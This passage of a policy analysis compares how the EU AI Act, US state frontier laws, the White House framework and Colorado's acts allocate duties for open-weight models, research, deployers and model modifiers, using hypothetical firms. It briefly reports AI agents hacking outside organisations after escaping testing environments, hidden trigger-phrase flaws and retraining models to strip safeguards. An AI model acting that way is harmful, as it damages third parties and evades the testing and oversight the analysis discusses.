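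Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) also describes a framework limited to closed models, with a clause saying that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Unlike the Journal, it doesn't describe the exclusion as limited to American companies. The difference has little practical effect, because Chinese developers were never likely to submit their models. As a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "China doesn't care about that." Restrictions on the use of Chinese models are being negotiated separately.

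Because the testing is voluntary, the exemption lifts some pressure but no legal duty. Executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns about the model came up later. Google has to weigh that risk before a release, while Nvidia, a leading American publisher of open-weight models, does not. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies they were considering adding open models to the testing, according to Mitchell.

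Other federal testing fills little of the gap. Neither Meta nor Nvidia is a party to the pre-release testing agreements that CSIS lists for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### How much the September accord makes up for

On 29 September, Meta, Nvidia and four other companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Because these commitments concern how a company runs itself, they could cover the open-weight models that the August framework leaves out. For example, if Nvidia's controls include a safety check before every release, an auditor could find out whether Nvidia carried it out.

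That is still far from government testing. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure without learning how well the model can hack, whereas the August framework relies on a classified benchmark built to measure that ability. The companies also choose their own auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

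Because the accord is voluntary, a signer could skip an audit without breaking any law. The accord also doesn't cover open-weight developers that didn't sign it, such as Reflection and Arcee AI. It could offset more of the exemption if the White House made it binding, which officials are considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### What Brook has to document and cannot know

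Brook builds its triage tool on Alder Mini and starts selling it in Europe after the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Brook then needs technical documentation for the tool, in the simplified form for small firms. Under Annex IV of the Act, the documentation must include how Brook used and changed any pre-trained model, where the training data came from and how Brook tested the tool.

Brook knows the answers for its own work because it chose the hospital records, ran the retraining and measured the errors. Brook relies on what Alder published for answers about the earlier work.

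If Alder Mini were closed, Alder would have to give Brook a description of the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and information on the type, origin and curation of its data. Brook still gets most of the first three, because Alder has to publish similar information to qualify for the exemption. Brook mainly loses detail about the data. Alder's public summary of the training content covers some of it, but may not explain how Alder filtered the data or what data it used for testing.

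This can affect patients. Suppose Brook tests its tool on 1,000 published emergency cases and it ranks 930 of them correctly. If 400 of those cases were in Alder's training data, the tool may have got all 400 right from memory. In that case, it got 530 of the other 600 right, or 88% instead of 93%. Brook can protect itself by testing on new cases from Carrow, at its own expense. But no practical amount of testing would rule out a hidden flaw that appears only in response to a rare phrase, and the weights don't come with a record of whether Alder looked for one.

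Article 25(4) of the Act may give Brook a claim to more. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* counts this article among the Act's open-source exemptions, but the exemption is for tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models". The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* also lists AI models among the things a supplier may supply. They are missing from the earlier wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* preserves.

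Read literally, the law requires Alder to have a written agreement with Brook, even though Article 53(2) exempts Alder from giving Brook documentation. It is unclear how the two rules fit together. Alder may not know that Brook exists, and could argue that posting a file for anyone to download doesn't make it Brook's supplier. Brook has no contract with Alder and no payment to withhold. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, Brook will probably have to do extra testing and record what it couldn't find out. Brook therefore takes on only part of the duty lifted from Alder, and no one takes on the rest.

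### The dispute over exempting open weights

One argument for exempting open-weight models is that it protects access to them. Carrow can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so patient records stay in the building and no supplier can withdraw or change the model. A university can study how the model works inside. Many publishers earn nothing from these uses, and a small group of volunteers might stop publishing if every release required extensive documentation and a representative in Brussels. This is a good reason to spare small publishers the paperwork, but a weak reason to spare Nvidia.

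The second and more political argument is about competition. In 2026 a group of companies signed an open letter defending open models while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* counts 25 signers, among them Microsoft, IBM, Dell, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A post promoting the letter says that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". The signers might also worry about falling behind, since the same article reports that Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 on an index of general ability, against 53.9 for Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot. New duties for American publishers could widen that gap.

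The signers also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and five signers already publish weights, including Mistral, on whose behalf France lobbied during the EU negotiations. Their support would be unsurprising whether or not open models make anyone safer.

Supporters also argue that outsiders can inspect an open model and find flaws that its developer missed. This is true, and it's the best justification for the EU's exemption from documentation duties. But outside inspection starts after release, so by the time a researcher discovers that a model is good at hacking power stations, attackers already have the model too.

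Critics object mainly that nobody can take a release back. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a provider to recall a general-purpose model from the market. Alder could comply by deleting its download page, but every existing copy would keep working. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and Alder would have no logs showing that they had done so. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) concedes that open release can make evaluation easier, but adds, "A model's risk does not disappear because its weights are downloadable."

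The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) replies that open and closed models have different lifecycles, so identical treatment would produce paperwork without equal protection. This is true of the August framework's limits on which employees can use a model during the review and its requirement for detailed access logs, since there is less point in guarding a file that everyone will have a month later. But the argument is wrong about testing. A test of hacking ability works equally well on both kinds of model, and an open-weight publisher needs the result more because its last chance to act on the result is before release.

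A better reply is that open models trail the best closed ones. By the time an open model can do something dangerous, the government may already have tested a closed model with the same ability, and defenders may have had months to prepare. But the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, so the exemption matters only when an open model has caught up, and then the reply no longer holds.

Supporters can still point out that testing Nvidia's models would do nothing about Moonshot's. An attacker who can download an equally capable Chinese model gains little from an American one. How much this weakens the case for testing depends on which country has the better open models at the time. The burden of testing is small, since the review is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days.

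The EU's rule addresses these arguments better than the White House's does. It lifts documentation duties where publishing a model already provides some of the same information. It restores them, and adds risk evaluation, for models whose release could do the most harm before anyone recognized the mistake. Its weakness is the compute threshold. An open model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could be very good at hacking and still be exempt, unless the Commission designated it as a systemic risk before too many people had downloaded it.

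## Research exemptions in the statutes

Universities and companies build many AI models that nobody outside the laboratory uses. The EU AI Act exempts much of this work based on its purpose or stage. New York exempts certain institutions, and California has no research exemption. These differences matter most for powerful models that a company trains and keeps for its own staff.

### The two EU exclusions

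Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two research exclusions. The science exclusion, in Article 2(6), covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The pre-market exclusion, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, even if the developer planned from the start to sell it.

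Suppose Dunmore University builds a model of how infections spread through hospitals, purely to publish a study. The science exclusion covers the model as long as that remains its only purpose. Brook, the start-up with the triage tool, can use only the pre-market exclusion, which ends when the tool goes on sale. This saves Brook little work, because its risk management and technical documentation must be ready by then.

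The science exclusion covers a tool only if it is both developed and used solely for research, according to the University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation*. If Dunmore buys Brook's tool for a study, the Act still applies, because Brook developed the tool for sale. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* treats it as unclear whether the exclusion covers a system that its developer intended for practical use and later redirected entirely to research.

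The pre-market exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Brook needs no permission under the EU AI Act to test its tool on last year's records, but to try it on patients at Carrow before release, it must follow Article 60 of the Act. It must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, register the test and normally finish within six months, with one possible extension of six more. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The European Union opened this route to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in its July 2026 amendments.

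The limit on real-world testing applies only to the pre-market exclusion. Read literally, the Act would therefore let Dunmore test a purely scientific system on patients in a study without an approved testing plan, although medical law and ethical review would still apply.

### Can a company do exempt science?

Neither the pre-market exclusion nor the science exclusion in the EU AI Act mentions universities or non-profit status. Companies clearly benefit from the first, but how far they can use the second is uncertain. A recital keeps any other AI system used for research within the law, but the Act does not define scientific research.

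Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, looks for a definition of scientific research in other EU laws. The chemicals regulation, REACH, separates research on products and processes from scientific research, which takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the AI Act's science exclusion would cover small, contained experiments, such as deliberately training a model to misbehave to study the misbehaviour. It would not cover work on making training more efficient, because that improves the company's products.

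The EU's data protection regulation, by contrast, counts applied and privately funded research as scientific and sets no limit on size. If courts followed it, Alder could claim the science exclusion for a very large research programme. The purpose of research is also hard to determine, since a method that Alder discovers in a pure experiment may end up in its next product. The European Commission acknowledges that stakeholders have asked for more guidance on the research exemptions.

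### Universities in New York and California

New York exempts universities only for academic research, but it exempts the Empire AI consortium for all its activities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) contrasts this with California, which has no broad university exemption even though its law creates a public computing cloud, CalCompute.

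The difference doesn't affect most academics, because the compute threshold already excludes them. Reaching 10^26 operations costs about $140 million in chip time, and few university projects come close. But a university that crossed the threshold in California could have heavier duties than a start-up. If tuition, grants and hospital income count as gross revenue, a university with $3 billion a year would be a large frontier developer, while Alder, with $200 million, would not.

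Two cases show how differently the three laws work. In one, Dunmore trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations as academic research, and its researchers then start a company, Elmgate, to sell it. When Elmgate puts the model on the market, the EU's science exclusion ends and Elmgate takes on a provider's duties. But the Act did not require Dunmore to keep records during the research, so Elmgate may have to reconstruct how the researchers chose the data and tested the model.

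Elmgate can't claim New York's exemption because it isn't a university. According to Baker McKenzie, the earlier bill followed the exemption with a rule about later transfers, and National Law Review also described the exemption as conditional. Without such a rule, the outcome depends on who "trained" the model. If Elmgate only sells the finished model, it has arguably trained nothing. Dunmore is exempt, so the model could then reach customers without any developer owing duties under the act. If Elmgate retrains the model, the state could count the original run towards Elmgate's total, which includes original training and later modifications, according to Morrison Foerster. Even then, Elmgate would have only a smaller developer's duties until its revenue passed $500 million. California's law avoids part of this problem because Dunmore would be a frontier developer from the start of training.

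In the other case, Alder pays Dunmore's laboratory to train the model. Under the EU Act, the science exclusion depends on what the model is for, so Alder's funding doesn't end it, but a plan to use the model in a product does. If Alder sells the model as its own, Alder is the provider, even though Dunmore trained it. In New York, Dunmore could claim the exemption if the project counts as academic research, and Alder could argue that it only paid for the training. The state might reply that Alder trained the model through the university. In California, Dunmore would have the duties regardless of who paid.

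### Colonna's argument about arbitrage

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, raised the problem of mixed projects in 2023, while the EU Act was still a proposal. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), an announcement of her seminar, she argued that the proposal failed to take into account that research increasingly crosses disciplines and involves both public and private bodies. Her concern is regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that the lighter of two sets of rules applies.

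Under the Alder and Dunmore contract, for example, the university can describe the project as science while the company holds the rights to the result. The words "sole purpose" in the final Act make it harder to claim the exclusion this way, because a commercial purpose alongside the scientific one defeats it. But an authority would have to establish what Alder intended, and Alder's plans may be vague or change. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* identifies the same risk in the final Act and attributes it to the lack of a common definition of scientific research. It also warns that a very strict reading could discourage legitimate collaboration.

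Colonna's argument is about what the rules allow, so it doesn't show that any company has used a university in this way. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) classifies avoidance tactics, including some aimed at the Act's scope.

### Models that never leave the company

The US state laws attach duties to training, so a large developer can't avoid them by keeping a model in-house. SB 53 requires the developer's safety framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and the developer must regularly summarise that risk for the state.

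New York's earlier bill also covered internal models. The AI Alliance, an industry coalition that campaigned against the bill, objected that it had no exception for research and development or for internal use. The final act closely follows California's law, so in both states a large company can't avoid the duties by calling a frontier model a research project.

The EU Act is harder to apply to internal use because its duties generally begin when a product goes on the market or into service. Pistillo argues that the Act still covers most internal use. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union, so a coding agent that Alder gives its engineers in Paris would count. Under a recital, a model also counts as on the market once Alder builds it into such a system. The Act may also apply if Alder runs the system in California and sends the results to staff in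 Paris.

The best counterargument is in the same recital, which lifts the duties for models when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Alder could say that this describes its research agent. Pistillo's argument would probably succeed if the agent helps to build models that Alder sells, but it might fail for an experiment that leads to no product. Internal use will remain an open question in Europe until a court or the Commission decides it.

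The answer matters because a company's most dangerous model may be one it hasn't released. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo notes that the evaluator METR, in a report covering February and March 2026, found that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Internal models may also have more access, since customers usually reach a model through a limited interface, while a research agent may need the company's code, computing power and security information. If such a model helps to train its successor, a flaw could spread to later models before any outsider has tested it.

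Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in 2026 in which AI agents had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

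The limit on real-world testing may not help the Commission much. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data and check compliance. An accidental break-in by an escaped agent fits that definition badly, even though the agent is acting in the real world. The Commission has a stronger argument if the company eventually releases the model, because providers of models with systemic risk must manage those risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the case is harder if the model is never released.

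### Who oversees exempt research

Ethics boards provide some of the oversight. Dunmore's board would review a study of live patients for consent, privacy and risk to participants. It would probably never review a project that trains a model to find flaws in software, because the project has no human participants. Under US federal rules, these boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Those effects are the main concern with a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

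Funders can make a grant conditional on safety checks, but they lose most of their influence when the grant ends. They also have no say over research that Alder pays for itself. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) contain recommendations for researchers, their institutions and funders on using generative AI as a research tool, so they are a poor substitute for rules on building a dangerous model.

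Company policies come closest to filling in for the missing duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all set thresholds for models that can speed up or automate AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. But each company chooses its own threshold, runs its own tests and can revise its policy. The framework duty in the state laws gives such policies some legal force, but it applies only to large developers, and New York exempts universities doing academic research.

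General law still applies to exempt research, and Article 2(8) itself requires pre-market research to comply with other EU law. But when exempt research takes place outside the large companies, often nobody has a duty to check beforehand what a model can do.

### The cost of regulating early research

The case for exempting early research is that most experiments never affect anyone outside the laboratory. Suppose Dunmore trains 200 small models a year and two of them become products. Ten hours of paperwork for each model would take 2,000 hours, roughly one employee's working year, and 99% of that time would be spent on models that nobody outside Dunmore uses. Researchers also don't know at the start what a model will be for, so an early risk assessment would be partly guesswork.

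Uncertainty about an exemption may also discourage researchers from sharing their models. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a position paper, argues that publishing a model may end its exemption. A later version, *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, warns that the Act's duties could apply in many more cases than AI researchers realise. Major conferences encourage researchers to share code and models so that others can check their results. A small laboratory that fears becoming a provider might keep its model private, which would give other scientists less chance to find the model's flaws.

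These are good reasons to exempt Dunmore's 200 small models, but not a run that costs $140 million or more. There are few such runs, the paperwork is a tiny part of their cost, and the model can cause damage before anyone decides whether to sell it. The one-tonne limit in REACH suggests a better rule, which would exempt scientific research up to a certain amount of training compute, whether a university or a company does it. Above that amount, developers would have to assess the model's dangers and secure its weights even if they never planned to release it.

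## Deployers and companies that modify models: who inherits which duty

Most organisations that use AI buy a finished product, adapt an existing model or build on top of one, and never train a large model themselves. The EU AI Act gives these organisations duties and can treat a user as a provider if the user changes the product. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not cover them. Colorado passed rules for users in 2024 and replaced them in 2026, removing an exemption for small firms.

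### Provider and deployer in the EU Act

Once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, Brook will have most of them for its triage tool because it is the provider. It must manage the tool's risks, test its accuracy, write the technical documentation and design the tool so that nurses can overrule it. Before selling the tool, Brook must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements.

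As deployer, Carrow must follow Brook's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the tool, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and tell patients that the tool is used in decisions about them. If the hospital is public or provides a public service, it must also assess the tool's effect on patients' fundamental rights before first using it. Since July 2026, it has been able to reuse the relevant parts of a data protection assessment for this assessment, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

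The definition of a deployer, which SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a patient at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no duties under the Act.

All these duties apply to the triage tool, which is a system. The model inside it comes with separate duties, which a different company can hold, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the supply chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Brook is both a fine-tuner and an integrator, so it needs to check its position under the rules for both models and systems.

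### Three events that create a new provider

In the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, Article 25 of the Act lists three events that make a deployer, distributor or other company the provider of a high-risk system.

One of these events is rebranding. If Carrow puts its name on Brook's tool and offers it to other clinics as Carrow Triage, Carrow becomes the provider. Only the rebranding rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently, so Carrow and Brook could agree that Brook will keep doing a provider's work. It is unclear from the article whether an authority would have to accept that agreement if Brook did the work badly.

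A substantial modification has the same effect, as long as the system remains high-risk. The Act defines it as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Installing Brook's planned updates wouldn't qualify, but retraining the tool on data from Carrow's own patients might. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses that AI systems change frequently, which makes it hard to decide which changes are substantial. In June the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification.

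The remaining event is a change of purpose. Suppose Carrow has no triage tool but subscribes to Alder's general chatbot, and its emergency department starts using the chatbot to rank patients. Without changing any code, Carrow has turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one, so it takes on all of a provider's duties for software it didn't write and can't inspect.

After any of these events, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but Brook would still be responsible for the copies at other hospitals. The original provider must help the new one unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk system. Alder could specify this in its terms of use and owe Carrow no help. Brook can't use this exception when Carrow rebrands the triage tool, because the tool was high-risk from the start.

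Read literally, the exception cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence under which Alder stops being the provider. But the exception then mentions only cooperation and documentation, so a court would probably limit it to those duties.

Alder also can't rely on terms of service that ban high-risk uses while advertising to hospitals. According to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy), such a ban is insufficient if the provider's positioning or examples promote those uses. If Alder's advertising did so, Alder would have been the provider of a high-risk system all along.

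### The one-third test for modified models

Article 25 deals with systems. For models, fine-tuning can produce a new model under the Act, but the Act doesn't specify when the company doing the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

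Suppose the original model had 500 billion parameters and took 3 × 10^25 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens. Brook would become a model provider if its retraining took more than a third of that, or 10^25 operations. At the chip prices used earlier, that many operations would cost about $14 million.

Brook's hospital records contain one billion tokens. Retraining the whole model on them once takes about 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^9, or 3 × 10^21, operations, which is one ten-thousandth of the original total. Because the number of parameters stays the same, the test depends only on the amount of data. To meet it, Brook would need more than 3.3 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used.

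Brook may not know the original figure. If the modifier can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of a legal threshold:

- For a model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- For any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations.

A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute therefore usually faces a stricter test, so a developer that keeps this figure secret can create duties for its customers. Suppose a company retrains the model above with 5 × 10^24 operations. If it knows the original figure, it is below the threshold of 10^25 and has no provider's duties for the model. Without that figure, it is above the substitute threshold and has all of those duties. For Alder Mini, which took 4 × 10^24 operations, the substitute is one-fortieth of the true threshold.

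It can also be unclear who modified the model. If Brook retrains a closed model through Alder's online service, Alder keeps the weights, and the guidelines list control of the weights as a factor that may be important.

A modifier that crosses the threshold for an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and new data, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only those changes and data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the risk.

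The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might then meet the test. Its draft from that April would have covered far more. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* reported a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10^21 operations, almost exactly what Brook's retraining takes. Under the final test, Brook avoids a second set of paperwork but keeps its duties for the triage tool, which it sells under its own name.

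The test can miss some dangerous modifications, such as retraining a model to drop its safeguards, because they can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission could still act in these cases, because the standard is a significant change in systemic risk and the compute figure is only indicative. But the Commission's FAQ presents the threshold more firmly than its guidelines do. It describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than one-third of the original training compute.

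Under the Commission's reasoning, it is up to the original provider of a model with systemic risk to consider smaller, foreseeable modifications in its own risk assessment. A model like Alder Mini has no such assessment, so nobody has to evaluate a modified version of it as a model.

A company can also inherit a model's duties without modifying the model. If Alder supplies its large model outside the Union under a licence that clearly excludes the Union market, and Brook builds the model into a product for sale in Europe anyway, the guidelines treat Brook as the model's provider. The model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so Brook would have to evaluate the model's systemic risks, a duty it could otherwise acquire only through an enormous training run.

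### What the 2026 amendments changed about contracts and information

The first version of the Act already required an original provider to cooperate with its successor. The July 2026 amendments specify that cooperation includes providing technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing and validation. If Carrow rebrands the triage tool, it can now ask Brook which patients the tool ranks badly and run its own tests. Brook can still protect its trade secrets.

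The amendments also extended the written-agreement duty to suppliers of AI models, as the section on open weights explained. DLA Piper expects contracts to allocate responsibilities including documentation, testing, logging, model updates and audit rights. If Alder changes a hosted model overnight, for example, Brook's test results will be for the old version, and Brook may not find out until a nurse notices strange rankings. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also suggests that providers and licensees address compliance by contract, because it is "not always clear" who must comply after a modification.

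The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would help companies that can't afford to negotiate. The provision on these terms lists suppliers of tools, services, components and processes, but not the AI models and systems that the amended duty covers. The Office could treat an AI model as a component, but it doesn't have to publish any terms.

### Users, hosts and builders under the US frontier laws

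The three US frontier laws have no equivalent of Article 25 because they apply only to whoever trains the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. New York borrowed its definitions from California, and CSIS describes the Illinois act as similar in structure, so these companies fall outside all three laws.

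Davis Wright Tremaine's list doesn't mention companies that retrain a model. Brook's 3 × 10^21 operations are far below the threshold, so the open question, as with Elmgate, is whether a state would also count the original training run. Counting it would extend the law to many of the small companies that legislators meant to spare.

Harm caused by a model in use therefore falls under older law. Sector law can apply before the harm occurs. Medical device rules may require evidence that the triage tool works, and hospital regulation sets standards of care. A landlord who uses a similar model to screen tenants has no device regulator, but housing and anti-discrimination laws still apply.

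Under negligence law, a court would examine what each company did. Carrow could be liable if its nurses followed a ranking that a competent nurse would have questioned, and Brook could be liable if it sold a tool it had barely tested. A claim against Alder would be harder, unless Alder had hidden a known flaw. The evidence would be spread across all three companies' computers.

Contracts between the companies then determine who finally pays. Suppose the patient wins $2 million from Carrow, whose contract with Brook caps Brook's liability at one year's fees, or $60,000. Carrow bears the other $1.94 million even if Brook's poor testing caused the error. If Alder's licence disclaims all liability, Brook probably can't recover its $60,000 from Alder either. The patient signed none of these contracts, so they don't limit what the patient can claim.

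### Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement

Colorado tried to regulate American users of AI directly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that helped make decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. It required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments.

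IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, points out that the act covered companies regardless of their revenue or number of customers. The act exempted small deployers only under certain conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Takes Lead in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* explains that, to qualify, a deployer needed fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees, could not train the system on its own data and had to keep to the uses the developer had specified. It also had to pass on to consumers any suitable impact assessment it had received from the developer.

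These conditions were sensible. A small landlord that uses a scoring tool exactly as sold knows little that the developer doesn't, but one that retrains the tool on its own tenants' data has changed it in ways the developer's assessment can't cover. The exemption lifted the requirements for a risk programme, an impact assessment and a website statement about AI use, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, but left the duty of care in place.

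The Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025) would have broadened the exemption. In 2026 the legislature replaced the whole act instead. Governor Jared Polis signed the new one on 14 May, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records, and its duties start on 1 January 2027. This is how deployers' duties changed:

| Deployer's duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
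| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | All sizes | Nobody |
| Risk programme, impact assessment and website statement | All except small deployers that met the conditions | Nobody |
| Notice to the consumer before use | All sizes | All sizes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | All sizes | All sizes, within 30 days |
| Correction of data and human review | All sizes, with review where technically feasible | All sizes, with review where commercially reasonable |
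| Compliance records for three years | Deployers that had to carry out impact assessments | All sizes |

Colorado's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), has no exemption based on the number of employees. Small deployers lost their exemption but gained few duties, because the duties it had spared them no longer apply to anyone. A landlord with twelve employees now has to keep compliance records for three years, as a large landlord does. It may still get some relief on human review, since it can argue that reviewing every rejection isn't "commercially reasonable" for a firm of its size.

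Component makers more clearly gained duties. The definition of a developer now includes a company that designs a component for a decision tool, but not one whose component ends up in such a tool without its knowledge. Developers must tell deployers about intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations and how to review the tool's output. A developer that withholds information a deployer needs for its notices must tell the deployer it is doing so.

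Exemptions now depend mainly on the sector. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) lists exemptions for hospitals and other organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and for their contractors. Medical devices under federal oversight are also largely exempt. Insurers that follow the state's own rules on algorithms generally count as compliant, and lenders and schools can often rely on notices they already send.

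If Carrow were in Colorado, it would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. It wouldn't have to explain the triage ranking to the patient with chest pain. Brook would be exempt too if it handled patient data on Carrow's behalf. But if Carrow used AI to choose among applicants for a nursing job, it would have all of a deployer's duties, because the exemption doesn't cover employment.

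General chatbots fall outside the act if nobody markets, configures or intends them for these decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids such uses. An employer that uses one to rank applicants anyway would probably lose the exclusion, because the employer intends that use. The policy then protects the developer, much as Alder's terms of use do in Europe.

Nobody inherited the duty to look for discrimination in advance. Anti-discrimination law still applies once a decision has harmed someone, and the new act preserves those claims. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own duties, and until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. Enforcement could also start late. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that a federal court had barred enforcement of either version of the law for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a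 motion the AI company x.AI planned to file.

### The example chain under the EU rules

Suppose Brook builds its tool on the open-weight Alder Mini and starts selling it to Carrow, a public hospital in Europe, after the high-risk duties begin.

| Duty | Holder | Information needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise the model's training content | Alder | Its own data records |
| Manage the tool's risks and test its accuracy | Brook | Its own tests, new cases from Carrow, details of Alder's data and testing |
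| Oversee and monitor the tool in use | Carrow | Brook's instructions, known failure modes, what happened to patients |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Carrow | Brook's description of the tool, the makeup of Carrow's patients |
| Report a serious incident | Brook, after Carrow alerts it | Carrow's logs and the patient's record |
| Evaluate the retrained model for dangerous abilities | Nobody | The weights and expertise in testing |

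Most of these duties fall to the company that can act on them. Carrow sees what happens to the patients, and Brook can redesign the tool. But as the last column shows, Brook and Carrow each depend on information that another company holds. Carrow can refuse to pay Brook until it gets the information it needs, but Brook has no such leverage over Alder.

The duties fit a company less well when it becomes a provider by accident. A hospital that uses a general chatbot for triage can't produce technical documentation for it, and Alder may have no duty to help. One defence of the rule is that Carrow chose the use and can comply by stopping it. The same defence applies to Brook, which could build on a different model from the one Alder excluded from Europe. But the defence works only if the company realises in time that it has become a provider, and a hospital department experimenting with a chatbot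 may not.

### Do contracts push duties onto the weaker company?

A contract can shift the cost of a duty more easily than the duty itself. Carrow can pay Brook to monitor the triage tool, but if Brook doesn't, the authority can still pursue Carrow. The EU rule for companies that put their own brand on a system may be an exception, because it includes a clause on contractual arrangements.

Brook, with fifteen employees, has less bargaining power than either Alder or Carrow. It will probably accept Alder's standard terms, while Carrow's purchasing department may demand that Brook cover every loss the tool causes. This can leave Carrow worse off than it expects. If Brook has promised to cover a $2 million judgment but has only $300,000 and no insurance, Carrow has to pay the other $1.7 million. A hospital that believes it has passed on the risk may also watch the tool less carefully.

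Colorado's new act limits such clauses for discrimination claims. Suppose a court awards $1 million to applicants whom a hiring tool treated unfairly, and finds Brook, the developer, 70% at fault and Carrow, the deployer, 30%. Brook's share is $700,000 and Carrow's is $300,000, and any clause that makes one cover the other's share is void. However, if Brook gave Carrow the required documentation, a clause can still make Carrow cover losses from using the tool outside its documented purpose. Both companies may also buy insurance.

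The exemption for hospitals doesn't extend to these liability rules, so the rules might also govern a claim that the triage tool ranked patients of one race lower. This is uncertain because the act defines developer and deployer in a part that doesn't apply to hospitals. The limits on contracts don't help with an ordinary negligence claim, such as that of the patient with chest pain.

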